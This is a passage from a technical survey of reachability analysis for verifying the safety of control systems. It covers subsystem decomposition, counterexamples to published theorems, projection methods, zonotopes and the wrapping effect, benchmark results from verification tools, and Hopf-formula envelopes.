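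That search relies on the paper's assumption that every connected piece of the wrong region, called an island, contains at least one state where V₁ = V₂. Any positive threshold flags such a state, so even a threshold that is too small gives the search a starting point on every island. The assumption held in the tests, but it isn't guaranteed for all systems. Suppose a grid for the baskets covers heights from 0 to 1 metre for basket 1 and from 1.5 to 3 metres for basket 2. After one second, the recombined value is wrong wherever the heights differ by less than 2 metres, but V₁ and V₂ aren't equal anywhere on the grid. A threshold of 0.4 would flag nothing, leaving values that are too high, so the analysis could miss unsafe states. An engineer who uses this method for a safety guarantee should therefore calculate a Δ that is provably large enough, or check the assumption for their own system.

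### Why the unsafe sets can miss part of the tube

When the unsafe set is an intersection, incompatible controls do not cause the analysis to miss unsafe states at any single moment. But building the tube from the results at each moment creates a second way to miss them.

A subsystem's tube doesn't show when the subsystem enters its part of the unsafe set, so Chen and colleagues recommend recombining the subsystems' sets for each moment and then taking the union over time. For a reach problem without disturbances, this gives the exact tube, because a state belongs to the tube if some plan reaches the target at some moment, and it doesn't matter whether we choose the plan or the moment first.

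In an avoid problem, the order does matter. A state is in the tube if every plan enters the unsafe set at some moment, which may differ between plans. It is in one of the sets only if every plan is inside the unsafe set at the same moment. The union of the sets is therefore always contained in the tube, but it can be smaller. Chen and colleagues state in Theorem 3 that the two are equal as long as none of the sets is empty.

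A small example contradicts this. A car can drive at any speed between 1 and 2 metres per second, but it can't stop or change lanes. Its position along the road is x and its lane position is y:

dx/dt = u, with 1 ≤ u ≤ 2

dy/dt = 0

A wall crosses the road and occupies 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.1 + y², so it is ten centimetres thick in the middle of the road and thicker towards the sides. The time horizon is one second.

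A car that starts at x = −0.5 and y = 0 hits the wall whatever it does, because it travels at least one metre. This state is therefore in the tube, but it isn't in any of the sets. After s seconds, the car is between −0.5 + s and −0.5 + 2s, depending on its speed. The state is in a set only if all of these positions are inside the wall. That requires s ≥ 0.5, so that the slowest car has arrived, and s ≤ 0.3, so that the fastest car hasn't left. No s satisfies both conditions, so the union of the sets wrongly classifies the state as safe.

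The theorem's condition holds in this example. At y = 1 the wall is 1.1 metres thick, and for every s up to one second there are starting positions from which all speeds put the car inside it, so none of the sets is empty. But the car never changes lanes, so the thick part of the wall doesn't affect a car in the middle of the road. This is a good reason to distrust the condition, because whether the analysis has found the danger in the middle of the road can't depend on whether a set contains a state somewhere else.

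The error is also large. In the middle of the road, the true tube runs from x = −1 to x = 0.1, but the union of the sets runs only from −0.1 to 0.1, so it misses 0.9 of the tube's 1.1 metres. If we add a third variable w that never changes and make the wall dangerous only when |w| ≤ 1, the example has exactly the form that the decomposition requires. The subsystems are then (x, y) and (w, y), the unsafe set is an intersection, and the union misses the same states.

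The gap in Chen and colleagues' proof is at step (58). They take a state outside all the sets and choose a plan that is outside the unsafe set at the end of the horizon. They then argue that this plan can't have entered the unsafe set earlier, because the state would then belong to the set for that earlier moment. But a state belongs to that set only if every plan is inside the unsafe set at that moment, and the argument only shows that one plan is. In the example, a car driving at 2 metres per second is well past the wall at the end of the horizon, so it is outside the unsafe set. After 0.25 seconds, however, it was inside the wall, while at 1 metre per second it would still have been 25 centimetres away.

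This is the theorem as stated in the 2016 preprint. Before relying on the result, it is worth checking whether the statement changed in the 2018 journal version. Chen and colleagues also extend the theorem to systems with disturbances, where the same step would need fixing.

In the paper's own numerical check, which used the Dubins car and the one-metre square, the union of the sets matched a tube computed directly in three variables. This is probably because timing hardly varies in that problem. Even the hardest turn puts a car heading straight for the square only about two centimetres behind after half a second, and the square is too wide for the car to cross in that time, so there is nearly always a moment when every plan has the car inside. The risk of missing unsafe states arises when the control can change the arrival time by more than the time it takes to cross the obstacle, as with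 a fast vehicle and a thin barrier.

### A recombined tube that is always sound

When the unsafe set is an intersection, a simple alternative is to solve each subsystem for its tube and intersect the back-projections. If every plan takes the whole system into both parts of the unsafe set at the same moment, then every plan takes each subsystem into its own part at some moment, so the state is in both subsystem tubes.

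This proof works for shared controls. It also covers disturbances, because a disturbance rule that forces the whole system into danger also forces each subsystem into danger. In terms of values, max(V₁, V₂) is never greater than V, as soundness requires. In the three-variable version of the wall example, the intersection gives the exact tube, including the 0.9 metres that the union missed.

However, the result may be too large. Suppose a vehicle with no steering starts at p_x = −2.5 and p_y = −1 and moves at 1 metre per second in both the x and y directions. The unsafe set is the square with |p_x| ≤ 0.5 and |p_y| ≤ 0.5. The vehicle is in the y strip between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds and in the x strip between 2 and 3 seconds, so it never enters the square. But with a three-second horizon, its starting state is in both subsystem tubes, so the intersection classifies it as unsafe.

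If there is no shared disturbance, the union of the recombined sets lies inside the true tube, and the true tube lies inside the intersection of the subsystem tubes. An engineer can compute both the union and the intersection from the same small grids. Apart from grid errors, states in the union are certainly unsafe, and states outside the intersection are certainly safe. If the region between the two is small, there is little to gain from an analysis that takes more computation. If it is large, a safety controller should use the intersection.

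### Splitting the task instead of the state

Engineers would like to analyse each stage of a multi-stage task separately. Jiang, Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues (2024) use a tree of logical conditions to guarantee that a vehicle completes a parking manoeuvre. In *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Chen, Li and Yin solve a cascade of problems for a system that must visit targets in a fixed order while satisfying constraints between visits. Splitting by stage doesn't reduce the number of state variables, but it lets a standard solver handle a complicated task.

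Hirsch and colleagues' method solves the second task first. It then restricts the first task's target to states where the system meets the first goal and can still guarantee the second task. In this method, a positive score means that the task succeeds.

With a disturbance, their proof of exactness needs a monotonicity condition, that starting the second task later never makes the overall task easier. To state it precisely, let q(x(t), t) be positive while the system satisfies the first stage's constraints, and let J₀(x, s) be the score for the second task if it begins at time s on trajectory x. For any starting time t and any two switching times s₁ ≤ s₂, the condition is:

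min{ min over [t, s₁] of q, J₀(x, s₁) } ≥ min{ min over [t, s₂] of q, J₀(x, s₂) }

This condition must hold on every trajectory. Reaching a target and staying safe before and afterwards always meets it. The method also covers targets that the system may visit in any order, but it then needs a separate solution for every combination of remaining targets, or 31 solutions for five targets and 1,023 for ten.

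Hirsch and colleagues' counterexample has one position variable and no control, so we can picture it as a boat drifting without an engine. The current moves it at up to 1 kilometre per hour in either direction, and it starts at position 0 at hour 0. It has to check in and then stay out of trouble until hour 4:

- Between hours 1 and 2, it can check in if its position is below 1.5 kilometres.
- Between hours 3 and 4, it can check in if its position is below 2.75 kilometres.
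- Once it has checked in, it must not be at or below 1.5 kilometres at any time between hours 2 and 3.

The boat succeeds whatever the current does. If the boat is below 2.75 kilometres at hour 3, it can check in just afterwards, when the dangerous period is over. If it is at 2.75 kilometres or beyond, it must have been above 1.5 kilometres throughout the previous hour, so an early check-in would have been fine.

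The split analysis gives the opposite answer. After an early check-in, the current could carry the boat back into the forbidden stretch, so the second task isn't guaranteed and the modified target excludes the early option. Only the late check-in is left, and a steady forward current carries the boat past 2.75 kilometres before that check-in opens, so the analysis gives a negative value. It mistakenly counts two threats that can't both happen, since the current can't carry the boat back and forward at the same time. The monotonicity condition fails here because switching later can help. If the boat stays at position 0, the second task fails when started at hour 0 but succeeds when started at hour 4.

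The split analysis is too pessimistic here because it combines two incompatible plans for the disturbance, whereas for the baskets it was too optimistic because it combined two incompatible plans for the control. Hirsch and colleagues prove that the true value is always at least the split value, because the control can follow its plan for the modified target and then its plan for the second task. This half of their proof doesn't use the monotonicity condition, so a positive split value guarantees that the system can complete the task even when the condition fails.

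The pessimistic answer may also be more useful in practice. The true value counts the boat as successful if at least one check-in time turns out to have worked, even if nobody could have known that at the time. A captain has to decide when to check in without knowing what the current will do. If they check in early, the current may carry the boat back, and if they wait, it may carry the boat too far.

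## Dropping variables by treating them as disturbances

If a system doesn't split into self-contained subsystems, we can still drop some of its variables, as long as we assume the worst about them. Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at up to 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs at most 2 metres to stop. An exact analysis uses two variables, the gap z and the speed v. To use only the gap, we treat the speed as a disturbance that can change to any value between 0 and 2 m/s at any instant.

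The result is sound, but it becomes more conservative as the horizon grows. The analysis always assumes the worst-case speed of 2 m/s, so the unsafe margin grows by 2 metres for every second of the horizon.

| Time horizon | True unsafe margin at 2 m/s | Margin with speed as a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.5 m | 2 m |
| 2 seconds | 2 m | 4 m |
| 3 seconds | 2 m | 6 m |
| 10 seconds | 2 m | 20 m |

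Dropping the speed as a state variable also makes braking ineffective in the smaller model. Braking acts only on the speed, which is now a disturbance and can be 2 m/s even after three seconds of full braking.

### The equation for the smaller model

Mitchell and Tomlin developed this idea into a general method. Suppose we drop x₃ from a system with variables x₁, x₂ and x₃. The smaller problem starts from the lowest value that g takes over all x₃, so a pair (x₁, x₂) counts as unsafe if any value of x₃ would make it unsafe.

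A value function of x₁ and x₂ alone doesn't change along the x₃ direction. Its slope λ₃ is therefore zero, and the term λ₃f₃ disappears from the Hamiltonian. But x₃ may still affect how fast x₁ and x₂ change, so the method uses its worst value:

H₁₂(x₁, x₂, λ) = max_u min_d min_{x₃ ∈ R} [ λ₁f₁(x, u, d) + λ₂f₂(x, u, d) ]

Here R is the range of values that x₃ may take. The extra minimum can only lower H, so as the horizon lengthens, the value falls at least as fast as it would without that minimum. For the vehicle, the value's slope in z is 1 and the gap changes at rate −v, so H is −2 and the value is z − 2τ. The unsafe region is then z ≤ 2τ, as in the table.

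This is sound because the smaller model can reproduce every trajectory of the full system. From any state in the true tube, the disturbance has a rule that forces the full system into the unsafe set whatever the control does. In the smaller model, the disturbance can follow the same rule and also set x₃ at each instant to the value it would have had in the full system. Then x₁ and x₂ move exactly as they would in the full system, so the smaller model also enters its unsafe set. The smaller model also allows many trajectories that the full system cannot produce.

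The back-projection of the smaller tube therefore contains the true tube. An engineer can solve several smaller models, each with different variables missing, and intersect their back-projections. The intersection is sound even if the models share a control, because each back-projection contains the true tube on its own.

### How much a projection loses

Mitchell and Tomlin tested the method on their two aircraft, keeping the relative position and dropping the relative heading. The full three-variable tube took about 20 minutes to compute. The two-variable version took less than one minute on a finer grid. To within the grid's resolution, it matched the projection of the true tube, which is the best result any analysis that ignores heading could give.

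Unlike the vehicle's margin, the unsafe zone stopped growing after about 2.6 seconds. Even if the pursuer can change heading instantly, it is no faster than the evader, so it can't keep closing the gap forever. But the evader now has to keep the same distance at every heading. When the aircraft fly in the same direction, the true tube is only the collision circle, while the projection still uses a zone large enough for a head-on approach.

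Weekly and Bayen's solver has since made this shortcut unnecessary for two aircraft, but the shortcut is still useful for systems too large to solve on a full grid.

A projection's accuracy depends heavily on which coordinates it keeps. In Mitchell and Tomlin's second example, a ball of radius 0.3 circles a vertical axis. They track it forward in time, because that is easier to picture, in three planes, one seen from above and two from the side. The view from above lacks only the height, which doesn't affect the motion, so the ball's outline remains a circle. Each side view lacks a horizontal coordinate that does affect the motion, and after half a turn its circle has spread into a rectangle.

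The side views would spread even further without *clipping*, which removes any part of one projection that the others rule out. At the start, the intersection of the three back-projections has about 12 percent more volume than the ball. After half a turn, it is roughly a cylinder, with 50 percent more volume than the ball.

They then tilted the axis of rotation by 45 degrees and kept the same three planes. No projection now captured the whole motion, so none could clip the others effectively, and the approximation grew much larger. Adding a projection onto a plane that matches the motion fixes this. Such a plane is easy to find for a rotating ball but may be hard to find for a system whose structure is less obvious.

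### Using the approximation to limit the missing variable

Much of the pessimism comes from values of the missing variable that pose no danger. For example, a vehicle moving at 0.5 m/s can easily stop within 1.9 metres. Restricting the disturbance to speeds that are too high for the current gap would keep the margin at or below 2 metres, but this requires knowing the true tube, which we are trying to avoid computing.

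Mitchell and Tomlin use the current approximation instead. At each time step, x₃ may take only those values for which (x₁, x₂, x₃) lies in the intersection of the back-projections so far. In the side view of the ball that lacks x₂, x₂ can initially range from 0.25 to 0.85 at the centre of the circle, but can only be 0.55 at its left and right edges.

They conjectured that the result is still sound but did not prove it. Their existing theory covers a missing variable with a fixed range, such as a heading between 0 and 360 degrees, but not one whose range changes with time and state. Earlier work on state-dependent ranges had covered only problems without a disturbance. A proof would also have to show that if the approximation contains the true tube at one step, it also contains it at the next step.

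The conjecture is probably true. While the disturbance is forcing the system towards the unsafe set, the system stays inside the true tube for the time remaining. The missing variable therefore stays inside the tube's range, and inside the range of any set that contains the tube.

The solver takes the range from the previous step's set, but a state that is about to join the tube lies just outside that set. Mitchell and Tomlin therefore enlarge the set by a small multiple of the grid spacing. This should usually be enough, because solvers limit the time step so that the state moves less than one grid cell per step.

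Li and Chen based a method on this moving range, using their dependency diagram to choose the subsystems. They split their four-variable chain into (z₁, z₂), (z₂, z₃) and (z₃, z₄), and solved all three at the same time. The first subsystem depends on z₃ but doesn't include it, so at each step the method gets the range of z₃ from the second subsystem's current tube at the same value of z₂. It gets the range of z₄ for the second subsystem from the third in the same way. The approximation took 2.5 seconds, compared with 420 seconds for the full calculation, and produced a tube only a little larger than the true one.

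They also computed a two-second tube for the six-variable bicycle model of a car in 17 minutes, using subsystems of at most three variables. They had no full solution to compare it with. In simulation, a car that started outside the tube stayed safe and one that started inside entered the unsafe set, but two runs are weak evidence about a six-variable region.

The method works best when the unsafe set limits the variables that link the subsystems. In the chain example, every unsafe state has z₂ below −4 and z₃ below −2, so the second subsystem gives the first a useful range from the start. In our vehicle example, the wall limits only position. Every speed is therefore dangerous at some gap, and bounding the speed this way would leave its range at 0 to 2 m/s.

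Li and Chen's Theorem 1 may not settle the conjecture. It states that each subsystem's value is nowhere greater than the true value, which would make the tube sound. But step (22) of the proof compares the true Hamiltonian with a minimum over all values of the missing variables, while the algorithm searches only the restricted range.

The theorem is false as stated. Consider a car at rest 10 metres from a wall, with a constant acceleration a towards it. Suppose a state is unsafe only if the gap z is zero or less and a is between −1 and 1 m/s², so that g = max(z, |a| − 1). The subsystems are (z, v) and (v, a), where v is the car's velocity. If a is 1.5 and the horizon is four seconds, the true value is 0.5, because the car reaches the wall but its acceleration stays 0.5 above the unsafe range. The (z, v) subsystem includes accelerations only up to 1, so the gap shrinks by at most 8 metres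 and the computed value is 2 instead of 0.5.

The example shows that the computed value can overstate how far a state is from danger, even if its sign is right. Both values are positive, so the method correctly classifies the car as safe. The example therefore doesn't disprove the conjecture, which concerns only the tube.

The conjecture still seems to lack a complete proof. An engineer who needs a guarantee can use a constant range for each missing variable, or a bound on its effect known in advance. In *Computation of an Over-Approximation of the Backward Reachable Set*, Stipanović, Hwang and Tomlin prove that their subsystem approximations are sound when such a bound exists. On a two-aircraft problem, their method took 0.2 seconds, compared with about 15 minutes for the exact set on a different computer. Keeping three of the four variables in one subsystem took 0.31 seconds and gave a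 tighter result.

### When the computed set has to be too small

In a reach problem, the computed set must lie inside the true set. The same goes for an aircraft's flight envelope, the set of speeds, angles and other conditions in which it can fly safely. If the computed envelope is too large, the analysis treats some dangerous states as safe.

A back-projection can't provide this kind of *under-approximation*. It includes every value of the missing coordinate, so it can't fit inside a set that limits that coordinate. For instance, an envelope that restricts both speed and pitch can't contain a region that allows every pitch.

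If we compute the states from which the aircraft can't remain inside the envelope, projecting the unsafe set onto speed gives a sound but useless result. It is sound because it over-approximates those states. But the unsafe set is everything outside the envelope, and at any speed some pitch puts the aircraft there, so the projection makes every speed unsafe.

Mitchell and Tomlin suggest turning the space inside out by dividing each coordinate by the squared distance from the origin. If the envelope is a disc of radius 1, the region outside it moves inside the unit circle, where two one-variable projections can enclose it in a square. Transforming back turns everything outside the square into a cloverleaf that fits inside the disc and covers 82 percent of its area. The method also requires transforming the system's equations of motion, and they demonstrated it only for the disc.

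In *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*, Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016) describe a simpler way to get an under-approximation for reach problems. They divide all the variables between two subsystems and, in each one, treat the missing variables as disturbances. In their example, a plane has to reach a square target by controlling its turn rate and acceleration. They split its four variables into (p_x, heading) and (p_y, speed).

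Suppose steering can bring p_x into the target's range however the speed varies, and acceleration can bring p_y into range however the heading varies. If the plane carries out both plans at once, it reaches the target, because each plan works no matter how the other changes the speed or heading. The intersection of the two back-projections is therefore a sound under-approximation. The subsystems need separate controls, as in other problems of reaching an intersection.

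Treating variables as disturbances makes the analysis miss most of the states from which the plane could succeed. To reduce this loss, Chen and colleagues divide the ranges of heading and speed into sections and solve each combination separately. Narrower sections make the disturbances weaker, but each solution covers only flights that stay within its own sections throughout. The best result used 16 sections for heading and two for speed, and captured only 21.7 percent of the true set's volume. With 100 grid points per variable, this took 50 seconds, plus 36 seconds to recombine the results, compared with 12.7 hours for the full calculation.

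Splitting the range this way needs more care in an avoid problem. A vehicle could start in one speed section and crash in another, so the analysis would have to count leaving a section as a failure.

### Weakening the coupling in linear systems

In a linear system, each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables and inputs. This makes it possible to reduce the coupling by changing coordinates, so that less of it has to be treated as a disturbance. Kaynama and Oishi (2010), in *Complexity Reduction Through a Schur-Based Decomposition for Reachability Analysis*, begin with the Schur transformation, which puts the system in this form:

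dz₁/dt = A₁₁z₁ + A₁₂z₂ + B₁u

dz₂/dt = A₂₂z₂ + B₂u

Here z₁ and z₂ are groups of variables, and the A's and B's are matrices. The second group evolves independently of the first but affects it through A₁₂. Replacing z₁ with w₁ = z₁ − Xz₂ changes the coupling to A₁₁X − XA₂₂ + A₁₂. If some matrix X makes this zero, the coupling disappears. Otherwise, X is chosen to make the coupling as small as possible, and what remains is treated as a disturbance. The disturbance has a constant bound, equal to the size of the remaining coupling times the largest magnitude of z₂ in the second subsystem's own tube.

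Removing the coupling between two subsystems can make them share an input. In the system dz₁/dt = −z₁ + z₂ and dz₂/dt = −3z₂ + u, the input u appears only in the second equation. With X = −½, the new variable w₁ = z₁ + z₂/2 satisfies dw₁/dt = −w₁ + u/2. This equation no longer depends on z₂, but u now acts directly on both subsystems. Kaynama and Oishi warn that solving the subsystems separately can then miss unsafe states if the unsafe set is a union.

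The solution is to choose X so that the control disappears from the first subsystem, and to accept any coupling that remains. In the small example, this means setting X to zero and treating z₂ as a disturbance in the first equation. The result is more conservative, but the subsystems can no longer require different values of the control.

One test used a four-variable model of a Boeing 747 cruising at 40,000 feet, with the elevator as its only control. The safe region was a box with each transformed coordinate between −0.15 and 0.15. A state is unsafe if even one coordinate is out of range, so projecting the unsafe set onto a subsystem would make everything unsafe. The sound approach is to use the safe regions instead and call a state safe only if it is safe in both subsystems. The elevator then keeps the second subsystem inside the box, which limits that subsystem's effect on the first.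 With 41 grid points per variable, the decomposition took 55 seconds, compared with 7.9 hours for the full calculation.

In a later paper, *Overapproximating the Reachable Sets of LTI Systems Through a Similarity Transformation*, Kaynama and Oishi also rescale the first subsystem's coordinates to make the coupling smaller. This only changes the units. If the rescaling halves the coupling, it also halves the unsafe set's size in those coordinates, so the result is no tighter after transforming back.

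The largest example in the 2010 paper is an eight-variable model of a distillation column, split into four subsystems of two variables each. The whole analysis took 94 seconds with 101 points per variable. A full grid at that resolution would have about 10¹⁶ points, which made it impossible to measure how conservative the result was. Repeated splitting can add to the conservatism, because each split may leave more coupling to treat as a disturbance.

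## Enclosing the reachable states in simple shapes

A grid stores a value for every state, including many the system will never reach. *Set propagation* follows only the states the system can reach from a given starting set. It encloses them in a simple shape such as a box, moves the shape forward one short time step, and enlarges it to cover any error from that step. If no shape touches the unsafe set before the horizon ends, the system is safe up to that horizon from every state in the starting set. Tools that work this way have analysed linear systems with more than 100,000 variables, though nonlinear systems are still much harder.

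For a linear system, each step has the form

X(k+1) = ΦX(k) ⊕ V

Here X(k) is the set after k steps, the matrix Φ moves a state forward by one step, and V contains everything the inputs and errors can add. The symbol ⊕ denotes the Minkowski sum, which adds every member of one set to every member of the other.

The shapes also have to cover the moments between steps, or the analysis could miss a car that drives through the level crossing in that time. In *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices*, Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues (2018) handle this by starting from a larger set. They join the original starting set to its image one step later, fill in the space between, and add a margin because the true paths may be curved. Tools that run in "discrete time" skip this, so their guarantee covers only the sampled moments.

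### What a forward set can answer

A forward set, unlike a backward tube, contains the states the system could reach from its current state under any combination of control and disturbance. If this set does not overlap the unsafe set, the system is safe whatever control is applied. If they overlap, some choice of control might still keep the system safe.

Suppose the car from the first example is 44 to 46 metres from the truck and doing 20 m/s. It needs at most 40 metres to stop, so it is outside the backward tube. But the forward set includes the states of a car that never brakes, which hits the truck in a little over two seconds. To get a useful answer, we have to choose the controller before computing the forward set. With full braking, the car slows at 5 to 7 m/s² and stops 4 to 17.4 metres short of the truck, so this controller is safe.

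The forward set doesn't help us find such a controller. *ZonoReach* (El-Hajj, van Beers and Solanki, 2025) explains that working out which inputs lead to a chosen point in the set is a separate and often difficult problem. Its method uses a forward tube to choose an intermediate goal, then solves a small Hamilton-Jacobi problem around that goal to compute the steering. The method relies on local linear models without bounding their error, so it offers a way to reach a target but doesn't prove safety.

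A forward analysis also has to be repeated for each new starting set, whereas a backward tube classifies every state at once.

### Four ways to store a set

A *zonotope* is a centre c plus a list of vectors g₁, …, g_m, called generators:

{ c + α₁g₁ + … + α_m g_m : each α between −1 and 1 }

A square is a zonotope with two generators, and a third generator in another direction turns it into a hexagon. A tool can apply a matrix to a zonotope exactly by multiplying the centre and each generator by the matrix. It can also add two zonotopes exactly by adding their centres and combining their lists of generators.

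A *support function* gives a convex set's furthest extent in any direction ℓ:

ρ(ℓ) = max of ℓ · x over all x in the set

Each direction gives one flat boundary that the set can't cross. A *Taylor model* is a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that bounds the error. It can represent curved sets, and it keeps track of which starting state leads where.

| Shape | What the tool stores | Exact operations | Where error enters |
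|---|---|---|---|
| Box | a lower and upper limit for each variable | sums, intersections | rotations and other mixing of variables |
| Zonotope | a centre and generators | linear maps, sums | intersections, shortening the list |
| Support function | a rule for the extent in any direction | linear maps, sums, convex hulls | checking only some directions, intersections |
| Taylor model | a polynomial and an error interval | sums | nonlinear operations, whose high-order terms go into the interval |

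### The wrapping effect

An upright square 2 metres wide rotates about its centre by 45 degrees per step. After one step its corners lie on the axes, √2 metres from the centre, so the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. Rotating that box and enclosing it again increases the width by another factor of √2. After eight steps the square has made a full turn, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the square and has 256 times the area. This growth from repeated enclosing is called the *wrapping effect*.

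Enclosing the rotating set in a new box at each step can even make a stable system look unstable. If the motion also shrinks the square by 20 percent per step, the true set is 0.17 times its original width after a full turn, but the box grows by 13 percent per step and ends up 2.7 times as wide as the original square.

A zonotope avoids the problem because its generators rotate with the set. After eight steps the generators are back in their original positions, and the enclosure is exact.

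Disturbances make this harder to maintain. If a disturbance can move the state by up to 0.1 metres in each direction at every step, each step adds two generators. The zonotope then has 18 generators after eight steps and would have about 40,000 after 20,000 steps. Tools therefore limit the *order*, the number of generators divided by the number of variables. When the order exceeds the limit, they replace some generators with a box that encloses their combined effect.

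That box is subject to wrapping again. In the example, the true set extends 1.97 metres from the centre after eight steps. A tool that keeps the two original generators but boxes the accumulated disturbance at every step computes a bound of 4.62 metres, and one that boxes everything computes 19.62 metres.

The required order depends on the problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings that developers used in ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" between verification tools. In one problem, three vehicles drive in a platoon and may lose communication at any time. To verify a spacing limit of 50 metres, the tool CORA used zonotopes of order 400 and took 7.8 seconds. The stricter limit of 42 metres needed order 800 and shorter time steps, and took 25 seconds. But on a model of an electromechanical brake, the tool JuliaReach succeeded with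 order 1, which means plain boxes.

### Splitting a large linear system into blocks

A tool can also avoid wrapping by computing Φᵏ at each step k and applying it to the original set, instead of moving the previous enclosure forward. In the rotation example, boxes computed this way are never more than √2 times too wide, and they are exact after every quarter turn.

Bogomolov and colleagues combine this with a decomposition. They divide the variables into pairs, called blocks, and store only a two-dimensional set for each block. The matrices keep their full size. Block i after k steps is

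X_i(k) = Φᵏ_i1 X₁(0) ⊕ Φᵏ_i2 X₂(0) ⊕ … ⊕ W_i(k)

where Φᵏ_ij is the part of Φᵏ through which block j affects block i, and W_i(k) is the accumulated effect of the inputs. This works well because software can multiply matrices with tens of thousands of rows, while operations on sets become expensive at a few hundred dimensions. In two dimensions, a polygon also needs only about ten times as many sides to be a hundred times more accurate.

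The method accounts for every influence of one variable on another, but it does not track how variables in different blocks depend on the same starting values. Suppose s is an unknown starting value between −1 and 1, and after some steps one variable equals s and a variable in another block equals −s. Their sum is always zero. The block method correctly bounds each variable between −1 and 1, but it treats s as independent in each block, so it can only bound the sum between −2 and 2.

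The result is still sound. In any true trajectory, the value of block i is a sum of contributions from the starting values of all the blocks, and the formula includes each of those contributions. The combined set therefore always contains the true state, along with many states that can't occur.

For one multiplication by Φ, starting from a set that already splits into b blocks, the error is at most

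(b − 1)(α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + … + α_bΔ_b)

Here Δ_j is the width of block j, and α_j is the second-largest of the matrix blocks through which block j acts. If each block affects only one block, every α_j is zero and no precision is lost. For a stable system with a constant input set, the total error remains bounded regardless of the number of steps. If the input set changes over time, the method has to carry the inputs forward step by step, and their part of the result is subject to wrapping again.

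Bogomolov and colleagues keep the coupling between subsystems in Φᵏ, which helps to make the result precise, whereas Kaynama and Oishi treat the remaining coupling as a disturbance. The method is fast because it works with two-dimensional sets and skips the parts of Φᵏ that are zero. Bogomolov's team used a notebook computer to test it on engineering models with 8 to 10,913 variables. On the largest, bounding one variable over 20,000 steps took 23 minutes, but bounding all the variables did not finish within the time limit of about 28 hours. SpaceEx, the established tool they compared it with, crashed or stopped before finishing on the three largest models. On the other six, the new method's bounds were at most 22 percent wider than SpaceEx's, with one exception at 82 percent.

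In a separate comparison with the tool Hylaa, the method failed to verify two of nine safety properties that Hylaa could verify. Both involved a weighted sum of many variables, where ignoring the variables' shared history loses the most precision. The method is therefore likely to give looser bounds on such sums than on single variables.

### Bounding the error of a linear model

A tool can handle a nonlinear system by using a linear model and enlarging the set at each step by the largest possible modelling error. For example, a Dubins car with speed v and heading θ moves sideways at v sin θ. If its speed is 1 m/s and its heading stays within 0.3 radians of straight ahead, replacing sin θ with θ gives an error of at most 0.3³/6 = 0.0045 m/s. Over half a second, this adds about 2 millimetres to each side of the set. If the heading can reach 0.9 radians, the error bound is 27 times as large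 and adds about 6 centimetres to each side.

The error bound depends on which states the system visits during the time step, but those states are what the tool is trying to compute. Tools get around this circularity by guessing an enclosure and checking it. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) describes how JuliaReach does this. The tool computes a polynomial approximation and proposes an interval for the remaining error. It then substitutes the enclosure, which is the polynomial plus the interval, into the integral form of the equations of motion. If the result fits inside the proposed enclosure, the true solution does too. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the interval or shortens the time step and tries again.

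Large sets cause large errors, which make the next set larger still. On a model of two coupled oscillators with an uncertain coupling strength, CORA had to split the starting set into 13 pieces and add two artificial boundaries to keep the enclosure from growing uncontrollably. This took 526 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for JuliaReach's Taylor models.

The tools also differed widely on a seven-variable model of enzyme activity. With starting values uncertain by ±0.1, JuliaReach's final range for one variable was 0.031 wide, while DynIbex's was 2.07 wide, even though DynIbex had split the starting set 64 times. Both enclosures are meant to be sound, so the extra width comes from the method, not the system.

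### Linear envelopes for a Hamilton-Jacobi value

The same idea applies to a game where the control works against the disturbance. In *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Sharpless, Chow and Herbert (2024) replace a nonlinear system with a linear one and let an extra player, who works against the control, choose the modelling error. They can then use the *Hopf formula*, which computes the value at a single state without a grid. Bansal and colleagues note that this is fast enough for real-time use on linear systems.

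A change of coordinates first removes the state from the linear system's equations of motion. If g is convex, the formula for the value at one later moment is then

V(τ, x) = max over λ of { λ · x − g\*(λ) + ∫₀^τ H(s, λ) ds }

g\*(λ) = max over y of { λ · y − g(y) }

The search is over λ, a list with one number per state variable, so doubling the number of variables only doubles the list's length. Sharpless and colleagues cite earlier work that solved linear problems with up to 4,096 variables.

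For example, suppose an object is 2 metres from the centre of an unsafe strip that extends 0.5 metres on either side, and a current can push it at up to 1 m/s. Then g\* is 0.5 for λ between −1 and 1 and infinite elsewhere, and H = −|λ|. With one second remaining, the expression is largest at λ = 1, which gives V = 0.5. This is correct because the current can bring the object to within half a metre of the strip. If the model of the current could be wrong by 0.1 m/s, H becomes −1.1|λ| and V falls to 0.4.

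In an avoid problem, any λ gives a value no greater than the true value. For instance, λ = 0.8 gives 0.3 instead of 0.5. An optimiser that stops early therefore still gives a conservative result. In a reach problem, a value that is too low makes the set too large, so the engineer has to check that the formula is exact for the system.

Sharpless and colleagues prove that the value with the extra player never exceeds the true avoid value. The argument is much like the one for treating a missing variable as a disturbance. The extra player can always choose the error that the linear model makes, and then the linear system moves exactly as the nonlinear one does. The proof requires a bound on the error over every state from which the system could enter the unsafe set, and a forward-style enclosure can supply that region. If the engineer estimates the bound by sampling instead, the guarantee is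 only probabilistic.

Their largest test has five cars chasing a sixth, with 15 variables. A standard enclosure method showed that several pursuers could catch the evader, but this result includes cases where the evader steers badly. The Hopf method took 0.15 seconds and gave a positive value, which they interpret to mean that the evader can escape, and it did escape in a simulation.

However, the positive value doesn't prove this. Sharpless and colleagues compute a value for each pursuer and take the smallest, but the evader can steer only one way at a time. As with the two baskets, it might be able to dodge any one pursuer but not all five together, so the smallest value can be too high. They also check each moment of the one-second horizon separately, which can miss part of the tube, as in the wall example. Their theorem still holds for a single pursuer at a single moment.

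The envelope also becomes very loose if the linear model is poor. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) instead combines the Hopf formula with Koopman methods, which are used to find coordinates in which a nonlinear system behaves linearly. These coordinates are usually approximate, so a safety guarantee would need a bound on their error as well.

### What current tools can verify

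The table gives times in seconds for CORA and JuliaReach. The linear results are from Althoff and colleagues' 2026 report, and the nonlinear ones are from Geretti and colleagues' 2025 report.

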